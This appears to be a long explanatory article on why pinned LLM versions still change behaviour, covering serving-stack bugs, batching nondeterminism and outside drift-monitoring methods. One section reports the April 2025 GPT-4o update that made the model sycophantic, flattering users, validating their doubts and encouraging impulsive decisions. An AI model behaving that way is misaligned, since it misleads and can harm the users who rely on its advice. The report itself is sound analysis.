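The first version of the paper covered fewer tasks, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the paper had confused capability with behavior. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that companies don't repeat for each update. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, shapes how the model responds to a particular prompt, so a model can keep an ability but stop displaying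 it. They pointed out that the original code test checked only whether the code would run as submitted, not whether it was correct. The 70% result in the revised paper supports their objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main criticism concerned a test that asked the models whether a number is prime. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper used only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always "composite", so neither was working out the answer. The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. This does not settle the dispute, because the two sets of composites were chosen differently. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range, most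 of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March model could have done well by spotting these easy composites and calling everything else prime.

The distinction between capability and behavior helps in judging whether a model has become less able, but as the critics themselves say, it is less useful to someone whose program has just stopped working. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. An application with a fixed prompt fails until someone rewrites the prompt. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, did not claim a general decline either, telling Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse overall.

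### Two snapshots, and a common misreading

Chishti and colleagues mistakenly say that the fall from 52% to 10% happened "without any version change". Chen and colleagues compared March and June snapshots, which OpenAI offered side by side in its API. They make the error easy by describing the results as changes in the "same" service, but they name both versions in their methods section. *ChatLog* (2023), a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, correctly describes the study as using "a limited number of fixed versions".

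The mistake reverses what the study implies about pinning. Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots, so they measured the change that a developer using an alias would see when OpenAI moved it from the March version to the June one. A test for drift within a pinned model would send the same requests to the same snapshot on two dates, as the monitoring projects discussed later do. A developer who had pinned the March snapshot would have kept getting code without Markdown markers for as long as OpenAI served that snapshot and nothing else in the serving stack interfered. The fall from 52% to 10% is therefore evidence of the kind of change that pinning can prevent.

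### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27 it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On April 28 it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle.

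ChatGPT's users had no way to pin the earlier version. Whether developers using the API stayed on it depended on the model name in their code.

In August 2024, OpenAI introduced the API name `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which it defined as pointing to the latest GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the previous ChatGPT update, on March 27, 2025, was also the newest snapshot of `chatgpt-4o-latest`. The April 25 entry does not mention the API, and neither does OpenAI's longer account. Given how OpenAI defined the name, its users very probably received the sycophantic model too, and The Decoder reported at the time that the name still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI does not say whether or when it rolled back the API name separately, or whether the emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt helped developers, who write their own system prompts.

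The update did not affect programs that pinned a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, because those snapshots were all from 2024. Programs that called plain `gpt-4o` were also unaffected, because OpenAI happened not to have moved the alias, which still pointed to the August snapshot, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*.

Pinning passed this test, but developers could not pin every version they wanted to keep. The March 2025 model was available only through the moving alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`. OpenAI had promised a dated release with the March improvements "in the coming weeks", which Willison welcomed because he thought the alias was risky to build on. Four weeks later the sycophantic update arrived, and OpenAI's list of GPT-4o snapshots still contains nothing dated after November 2024. Anyone relying on the March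 model could wait for OpenAI to restore it, go back to a 2024 snapshot without the March improvements, or switch to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released to developers ten days before the update began.

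## Why can a pinned version still behave differently?

Programs that named a dated snapshot of GPT-4o avoided the sycophantic update because it came with new weights. Pinning gives less protection against changes to the infrastructure that serves the model. Anthropic tells developers that occasionally "infrastructure updates produce minor differences in observable behavior" while the identifier and weights stay the same, and that such an update is the most likely cause if a model's behavior changes under a stable identifier. The effect is sometimes larger. During one hour in August 2025, Anthropic's software sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and naming a dated snapshot did not prevent this.

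### What can change around the weights

A popular model runs as many copies at once, and a router can send a request to any of them. The copies share the same weights but not always the same settings or hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, each of which needs its own optimizations, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI engineers tested each type of hardware while looking into complaints about the company's coding agent, Codex. In October 2025, they found that some older machines did slightly worse and took them out of service.

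The backend configuration changes often, even for a dated snapshot. OpenAI's older API labels each reply with a code for that configuration, and Ristea and Mavroudis saw 37 different codes from `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` during two months of identical requests in spring 2026. A new code does not necessarily mean a different answer.

The arithmetic can change too. Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number, and keeping fewer makes a model faster and cheaper to run but less exact. A provider can switch to a different precision, a newer chip or a larger group of chips without touching the file of weights. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs, the graphics chips that run many models, can significantly alter the responses. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out long working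 before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can send the rest of the working in another direction. (Storing the weights themselves with fewer digits, known as *quantization*, is harder to classify, since the model then runs on numbers slightly different from the ones the provider released.)

The sampling code has its own settings. Claude's uses *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. At temperature 1, the digit in the invoice example has a probability of 0.993 and the quotation mark 0.007. With a threshold of 0.99, only the digit is kept, so the quotation mark never appears. With 0.999, both tokens are kept, and some totals arrive as text. A small change to this default could therefore cause or fix the wholesaler's problem.

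The code that enforces a schema can also have bugs. OpenAI found one in a similar mechanism in Codex that made the model produce token sequences unlike its usual ones, and some replies switched language mid-sentence. Tibo puts the share of affected sessions at less than 0.25%.

A safety classifier is a separate model that scores requests or replies for signs of misuse, and the provider's software blocks those that score too high. If the provider retrains the classifier or lowers the threshold, the main model's weights stay the same but more requests fail. The effect will probably be uneven, because a classifier is far less likely to flag an invoice for office chairs than one for laboratory reagents.

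Providers can also change a model's input by adding to their own system prompt or altering how their software encodes a request. OpenAI found that its API had started adding two extra newline characters around the list of tools sent to the model in Codex, but concluded that they did not affect performance. A new sentence in the system prompt is more likely to change the model's answers.

*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much work a model does before it answers. More effort generally gives better answers, but they take longer and use more tokens. If a request doesn't specify the effort, a default applies, and lowering that default can make answers worse even if the weights stay the same. This is the easiest of these changes to guard against, because a developer can specify the effort in every request.

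### Identical requests, different answers

Replies to the same request vary even when the provider changes nothing. This is deliberate at temperatures above 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why it also happens at temperature 0.

It starts with rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. The order of addition has changed the sum:

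$$(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 \qquad\qquad 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240$$

A language model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and their order can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from different users together in *batches*, which is more efficient than processing them one at a time. A large batch lets each of the chip's cores compute whole sums, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum among several cores and combine the results. This changes the order of the additions, which very slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, their ranking can flip, and the model then continues from different text.

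A pinned version can give different results for the same request mainly because the server processes requests in batches of varying size, according to Thinking Machines Lab and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A customer controls only one request in the batch and can't see the others. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a server produces exactly the same results when it receives exactly the same set of requests. In ordinary use, this rules out the common explanation that the differences come from parallel calculations on a chip finishing in an unpredictable order.

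To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

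Their fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the researchers had done little to make the new code fast. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has since adopted the approach. Deployers who run an open-weight model themselves can get repeatable answers if they accept the slower speed, but customers of a hosted model depend on what the provider runs.

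Drift is a change in how likely each reply is, so this variation is not drift. In the Feynman test, "New York City" came up in about 8 of 1,000 replies, so a developer who saw it once would have learned nothing about the serving stack. A rise to 80 in the next 1,000 would need an explanation.

Random variation between replies makes drift harder to detect. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed all their tests, but the next day its output failed a test for safe encoding. They took this as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change, though with so few runs of each prompt, chance explains it at least as well. They acknowledge that deployers have trouble distinguishing between new weights, a changed safety policy, a changed serving system and ordinary randomness.

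### Three bugs at Anthropic in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving stack intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The dates below are for Anthropic's own API.

| Fault | Models | Began | Fixed or rolled back | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | Fix began September 4, complete by September 16 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
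| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 (Opus), September 2 (Sonnet) | Not published |
| Likeliest tokens dropped | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | August 26 | September 4 (Haiku), September 12 (Opus 3) | Not published |

The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming *context window* of 1 million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. A conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to a wrong server during this period. Anthropic does not explain why servers configured for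 long inputs gave worse answers to short ones.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration on the servers that use Google's chips. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English reply or obvious syntax errors in code. A schema might not have protected the invoice program, since a supplier's name with a Thai character is still valid JSON. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's notice from the time, attributes 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 to a rollout of the software that runs the model. The dates match those of this bug.

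The third bug had been latent since the previous year. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. Engineers added a workaround. On August 26, 2025 (one passage of the postmortem gives August 25), they released new sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

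But the workaround had been hiding another fault, in *approximate top-k*, a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could make the fault appear or disappear. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method. The fix could also change behavior slightly, and Anthropic warned that in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

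Pinning did not help because all three faults occurred after the system had resolved the model's name. Requests for Sonnet 4 went through the same router and sampling code whether they used an alias or a dated name. The choice of host mattered much more. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs affected neither platform. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* concludes that a firm should keep the same model ready on a second host, in a different region.

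### Why the tests missed them, and what users noticed

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. These checks missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A rough calculation shows how noise can hide a fault of this size. Suppose the wholesaler checks 500 new invoices by hand each week, and the model normally reads 80% of them correctly. The standard deviation of the weekly score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

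$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. A fault that touches 0.8% of requests and ruins every answer it touches would lower the score by only 0.64 points. The wholesaler would have to check nearly 16,000 invoices before a fall of that size reached two standard deviations.

The bugs overlapped, which made them harder to diagnose. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users had no trouble, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also made it harder to find examples to reproduce, because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback.

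Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. In early August their complaints looked like ordinary feedback, but by the end of the month they were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. Specific examples helped engineers isolate the causes, and reports about Opus 3 led them to undo the sampling change on that model too. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company closed the incident on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

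Many developers probably had little idea of the scale before then. On September 9, Willison noted in *Anthropic status* (2025) that Anthropic's status page had described the routing problem as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. In the postmortem, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. It promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

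### When the product changes but the API does not

Claude Code is a program that calls Claude, much as the invoice program does. It supplies its own system prompt, sets the reasoning effort and controls how much of the earlier conversation Claude receives. In spring 2026, its users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

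On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes worked for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. A message in the product explained the change. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

A change to Claude Code on March 26 was supposed to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code would delete the model's old reasoning once, but because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept editing files without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

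On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

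None of the three changes affected the API. A program that called `claude-opus-4-6` directly kept its own prompt, effort setting and history, so the wholesaler would have noticed no difference. The changes did affect developers who had built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents. A developer who suspects that a product is causing a problem can send the same task directly to the API several times, with every setting specified. If the answers are as good as before, the product is more likely to be the cause than the model.

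The distinction between product and API is not always clear. OpenAI's Codex investigation found faults in both, including the older hardware and a feature that summarizes long conversations to make room for more text. Accuracy fell each time Codex used that feature within a session, and people were using the feature more often. Tibo reports no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

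### Later faults in the API itself

One API fault in 2026 would have hit the invoice program directly. From 16:10 UTC on April 22 to 01:59 the next morning, some requests for structured outputs, the feature that makes Claude's replies fit a schema, came back with reduced quality. *Incident History*, a copy of Anthropic's status notices, records that the problem depended on the form of the schema and did not affect requests without one. A wholesaler who had pinned the model and added a schema to make the replies more reliable could have received worse ones for almost ten hours. (Anthropic's assurance that the API was unaffected that spring concerned only the three Claude Code changes.)

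OpenAI has had similar incidents but explained them less fully. On May 15, 2026, it began investigating reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users", and it applied a mitigation about eight hours later, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reproduces an August 14 notice about incomplete, malformed or unexpected replies. The problem lasted about 11 hours and affected both the API and ChatGPT. Neither notice gives a cause. New weights are possible, but a fault in the serving stack is more likely when a provider can fix the problem within hours.

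Some notices are even vaguer. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), opened on October 27, listed three affected parts of the API but did not make clear whether the replies were worse or only slow. The difference matters to deployers because backup software can switch to another model when a request fails or takes too long, but, as Tech Trenches points out, it records a success when a bad answer arrives in a valid response.

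Some complaints that a model has changed are never traced to a cause. On October 24, 2026, Thariq Shihipar, who had just announced a departure from Anthropic's Claude Code team, asked publicly whether Claude Opus 5.5 had become "dumber". The post had more than 900,000 views by the next afternoon. An independent tracker that tests the model daily on the same 78 questions had found no change, but its results ended on October 23, the day before the post.

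## How often do fixed endpoints change, and how can an outsider tell?

That tracker could easily have missed a small change even if it had run on the right day. If a model solves 60% of 78 questions on average, chance alone typically moves the daily score by 5 or 6 points. The score also measures only whether the answers were right, but the wholesaler's program depends on their form too.

A more sensitive check compares the replies themselves. An outsider sends the same requests at two different times and calculates how likely the two sets of replies would be to differ this much if nothing had changed. Statisticians call this a *two-sample test*. Replies depend on both the model's weights and the serving stack, so the test can detect a change in the distribution of replies but can't identify which of the two caused it.

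A test like this can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a real change of a given kind. Outside monitors apply the test to an *endpoint*, which is one model served by one provider or host. For example, Llama 3 on Amazon Bedrock and Llama 3 on Azure are two endpoints.

### Comparing log probabilities

Some APIs return each token with the *log probabilities* of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so it is 0 for a certain token and more negative for a less likely one. In the invoice example, the digit has a log probability of −0.007 and the quotation mark −5.007. If the gap between their scores shrinks from 5 to 3, these become −0.049 and −3.049. The wholesaler would need hundreds of replies to notice from the text alone that bad totals had risen from 7 to 47 in 1,000, but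 a single reply with log probabilities would show that the quotation mark's had risen by almost 2.

Log probabilities vary between identical requests because the batch a request lands in affects the arithmetic. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks in August 2025 and saw the values fluctuate around an average. Their method therefore compares averages. In each period, a monitor sends a one-token prompt $N$ times, asks for one token back each time, and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list, since the missing token's value can't be higher.

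With $n$ different tokens, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the mean log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here is a small example with two candidate tokens, A and B, and four readings in each period.

| Reading | A, last month | A, today | B, last month | B, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
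| 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.04 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.58 | −1.16 | −1.08 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −0.61 | −1.22 | −1.02 |
| 4 | −0.53 | −0.57 | −1.14 | −1.06 |
| Mean | −0.51 | −0.59 | −1.18 | −1.05 |

The means differ by 0.08 for A and 0.13 for B, so $S$ is 0.105. To judge whether that is large, the monitor runs a *permutation test*, which ignores the dates and recalculates $S$ for other ways of splitting the eight readings into two groups of four. If nothing had changed between the two periods, the real split should look like any other. There are 70 possible splits, and only the real one and the same split with its groups swapped give an $S$ as high as 0.105. The probability of such a result by chance, the *p-value*, is 2 in 70, or about 0.03. With more readings there are too many splits to list, so the software tries a random selection.

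To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues altered five open-weight models to make 290 versions, by fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise. They compared each altered version with its original, and each original with itself, using ten readings on each side. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a comparison with an altered model produces a higher statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect score.

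| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. The price difference is much clearer than the difference in accuracy between the top two methods, whose 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). Log probabilities were far more sensitive to some changes, though. They reliably revealed the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the benchmark reliably detected deletions only at one in sixteen and model equality testing only at half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and changes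 the model's weights very little. The five models had at most 8 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply exactly to the large models that most deployers call.

### 189 endpoints over four months

Monitoring an endpoint costs 14 cents a year, which makes it affordable to monitor many. Chauvin and colleagues sampled 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Each hour, their software compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24.

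The study covered 42.8 *endpoint-years* (one endpoint watched for a year, or two for six months each), or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. Accepting every p-value below 0.05 would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms, so the researchers flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

That rule catches only large shifts. If the monitor had been tracking the token where the invoice program goes wrong, and the digit and the quotation mark were the only possible tokens there, the shrinking gap would have moved their log probabilities by 0.042 and 1.958. The average is exactly 1.0, so a change that multiplied the wholesaler's bad totals by seven would not have set off the alarm. A change that a provider rolled out gradually over a week could also go undetected, because each day's results would differ little from the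 previous day's.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
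| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. Anyone can download these models' weights and check that they are the same, but each host decides how to run them. The other three included one change to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. Most of the endpoints in the study served open-weight models, so their share of the changes exaggerates the contrast with closed models. Comparing rates is fairer. OpenAI and xAI together had one suspected change in 9.7 endpoint-years, while all the other providers had 36 in 33.1.

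No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes in the summer of 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least two of the 37 are double counts, where the same change appeared on the free and paid versions of a model. One change at Chutes was probably superficial, since the tokens had new spellings but the same probabilities.

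### What zero changes at OpenAI can mean

The result for OpenAI is the most relevant to pinning, because its endpoints in the study included dated snapshots such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Zero alarms does not mean a rate of zero. If large changes happen at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per endpoint-year, the probability of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years is $e^{-6.9\lambda}$. The highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing none is

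$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{6.9} \approx 0.43$$

The data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 0.43 large changes a year on each endpoint, or one every two years and four months. At that rate, a wholesaler who pinned a model for two years could well experience one.

This calculation treats the 19 endpoints as independent, but they surely aren't. OpenAI probably runs many of its models on the same software and hardware, and an alias and its snapshot are the same model under two names. In the extreme case where every OpenAI endpoint changes together, the study amounts to watching one system for about half a year, and the same formula gives an upper limit of about six changes a year.

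Still, luck alone probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's endpoints showed no suspected changes. The other nine providers averaged about one per endpoint-year. At that rate, OpenAI's endpoints should have had about seven, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 1,200 if changes occurred independently. The first token of the reply to "x" was very likely steadier for OpenAI's models than for the average open-weight model on a rented server.

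This is a narrow measurement. The reply to "x" would stay the same if a stricter safety classifier blocked invoices for laboratory reagents, or if a change made replies shorter without affecting how they begin.

### OpenAI's configuration labels

OpenAI's older API returns a configuration code in a field called `system_fingerprint`, and these codes seem to suggest the opposite. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of them between March 11 and May 10, 2026, from six model names in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. They sent the same prompt every time, in bursts of 100 requests, with temperature 0 and all other settings fixed, so that only OpenAI's side could vary.

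Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. Dated snapshots returned only somewhat fewer codes than aliases. `gpt-4.1` had 223 and `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` had 163, while the GPT-4o alias had 137 and its three snapshots had 37, 129 and 77. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's readings.

The codes do carry some information. The `gpt-4o` alias shared 121 of them with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two, which fits OpenAI's statement about where the alias points. But OpenAI doesn't publish what the codes mean, and a new one is weak evidence of new behavior. If OpenAI installs an update that makes its servers start faster, the code may change while every token keeps the same probability. Several configurations also run at once, so a customer's replies come from a mixture of them, and adding or removing one can have little effect on that mixture. Ristea and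 Mavroudis analyzed the codes but did not test whether the replies changed with them.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that an auditor can't use a code this unstable to check whether today's system is the one that passed last month's test. That is correct, and it doesn't conflict with the monitoring results. Both studies covered the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in it between June and December 2025, and Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes for it the following spring. The periods don't overlap, so the results can't be compared directly. The most likely explanation for both is that OpenAI constantly changes the configuration behind a dated name, but that these changes rarely shift the model's probabilities by much. Smaller shifts could be common, since neither study would have detected them.

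Outsiders are also losing this source of information. By May 2026, OpenAI had marked the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

### Detecting change from text alone

Log probabilities are often unavailable too. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Anthropic's API returned none in March 2025, according to a survey in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The field study therefore has no Claude endpoints and can't show how the three Anthropic bugs of August 2025 would have looked from outside.

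Much of the same team then developed a method that needs only the returned text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use what they call *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are tied as the likeliest reply. If the score of one token rises above the other's by $\delta$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

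If two tokens have exactly the same score, the model chooses between them with probability 0.5 at any temperature. If an update moves the scores apart by just 0.01, the higher-scoring token's probability rises to 0.5025 at temperature 1, and detecting that would take hundreds of thousands of replies. At temperature 0.001 it rises to 0.99995, so a prompt that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one, and a handful of replies is enough to notice. Ordinary prompts don't reveal small updates at such low temperatures because the model gives the same token before and after.

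Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and batching produce many near-ties that behave the same way. To find them, the software sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. The researchers found at least one border input on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. In tests on altered open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

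They also watched 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different Mistral model with 14 billion, so programs that called the old name began to get replies from another model. Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is a much higher rate than in the earlier study, but the rates aren't comparable because this study covered only cheap endpoints and used a different threshold.

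The newest models are the hardest to check in this way. The method requires a very low temperature, and some recent Claude models accept only the default. It also requires access to the first word a model produces, so the researchers could not use it on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

### Comparing an endpoint with published weights

Monitoring shows whether an endpoint has changed since monitoring began. For an open-weight model, an outsider can also check whether the endpoint initially matched the published weights, by running those weights on another machine and comparing the replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*.

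Their test measures how similar replies are to each other. For any two replies to the same prompt, $k$ counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. With $y$ and $y'$ as replies from the reference weights, and $z$ and $z'$ as replies from the endpoint, the distance between the two sources is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

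where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. If two replies from the same source match at 30 positions on average, and two replies from different sources also match at 30, the distance is 0. If the cross-source average is only 26, the distance is 8, and a permutation test shows whether chance could explain it. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognize its model's text later.) This is less impressive against the very small alterations in the later comparison, where the same test had an AUC of only 0.670.

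In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave replies that did not match Meta's weights at either of two common levels of precision. Every endpoint at Perplexity failed, and every one at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

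The audit compared each endpoint with Meta's weights, not with its own earlier replies, so an endpoint could fail without having changed. *AgentProv* (2026), a later paper on auditing AI agents, describes the 11 endpoints as having "silently drifted", which the audit did not show. The same test can detect drift if the reference replies come from the endpoint itself at an earlier date, and that version also works for closed models.

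Two hosts of the same model can differ greatly in stability. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 very short requests every few hours and adds up the evidence of change over time. In November 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot's own endpoint for its Kimi K2 model showed no change. The same model at DeepInfra triggered an alarm on nearly every check, which suggests that it varied constantly rather than changing on particular dates. In December the monitor flagged a third host, Parasail. Its staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, one of the few cases in which a company has confirmed a change detected from outside.

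### How a change can escape detection

The methods above assume that a host isn't hiding anything. Cai and colleagues studied hosts that might secretly swap models, because a company that charges for a large model can save money by running a smaller or quantized one.

In one study, classifiers trained to distinguish the text of four open-weight models from the text of their quantized versions were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same approach can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmarks did little better at detecting quantization, as the larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

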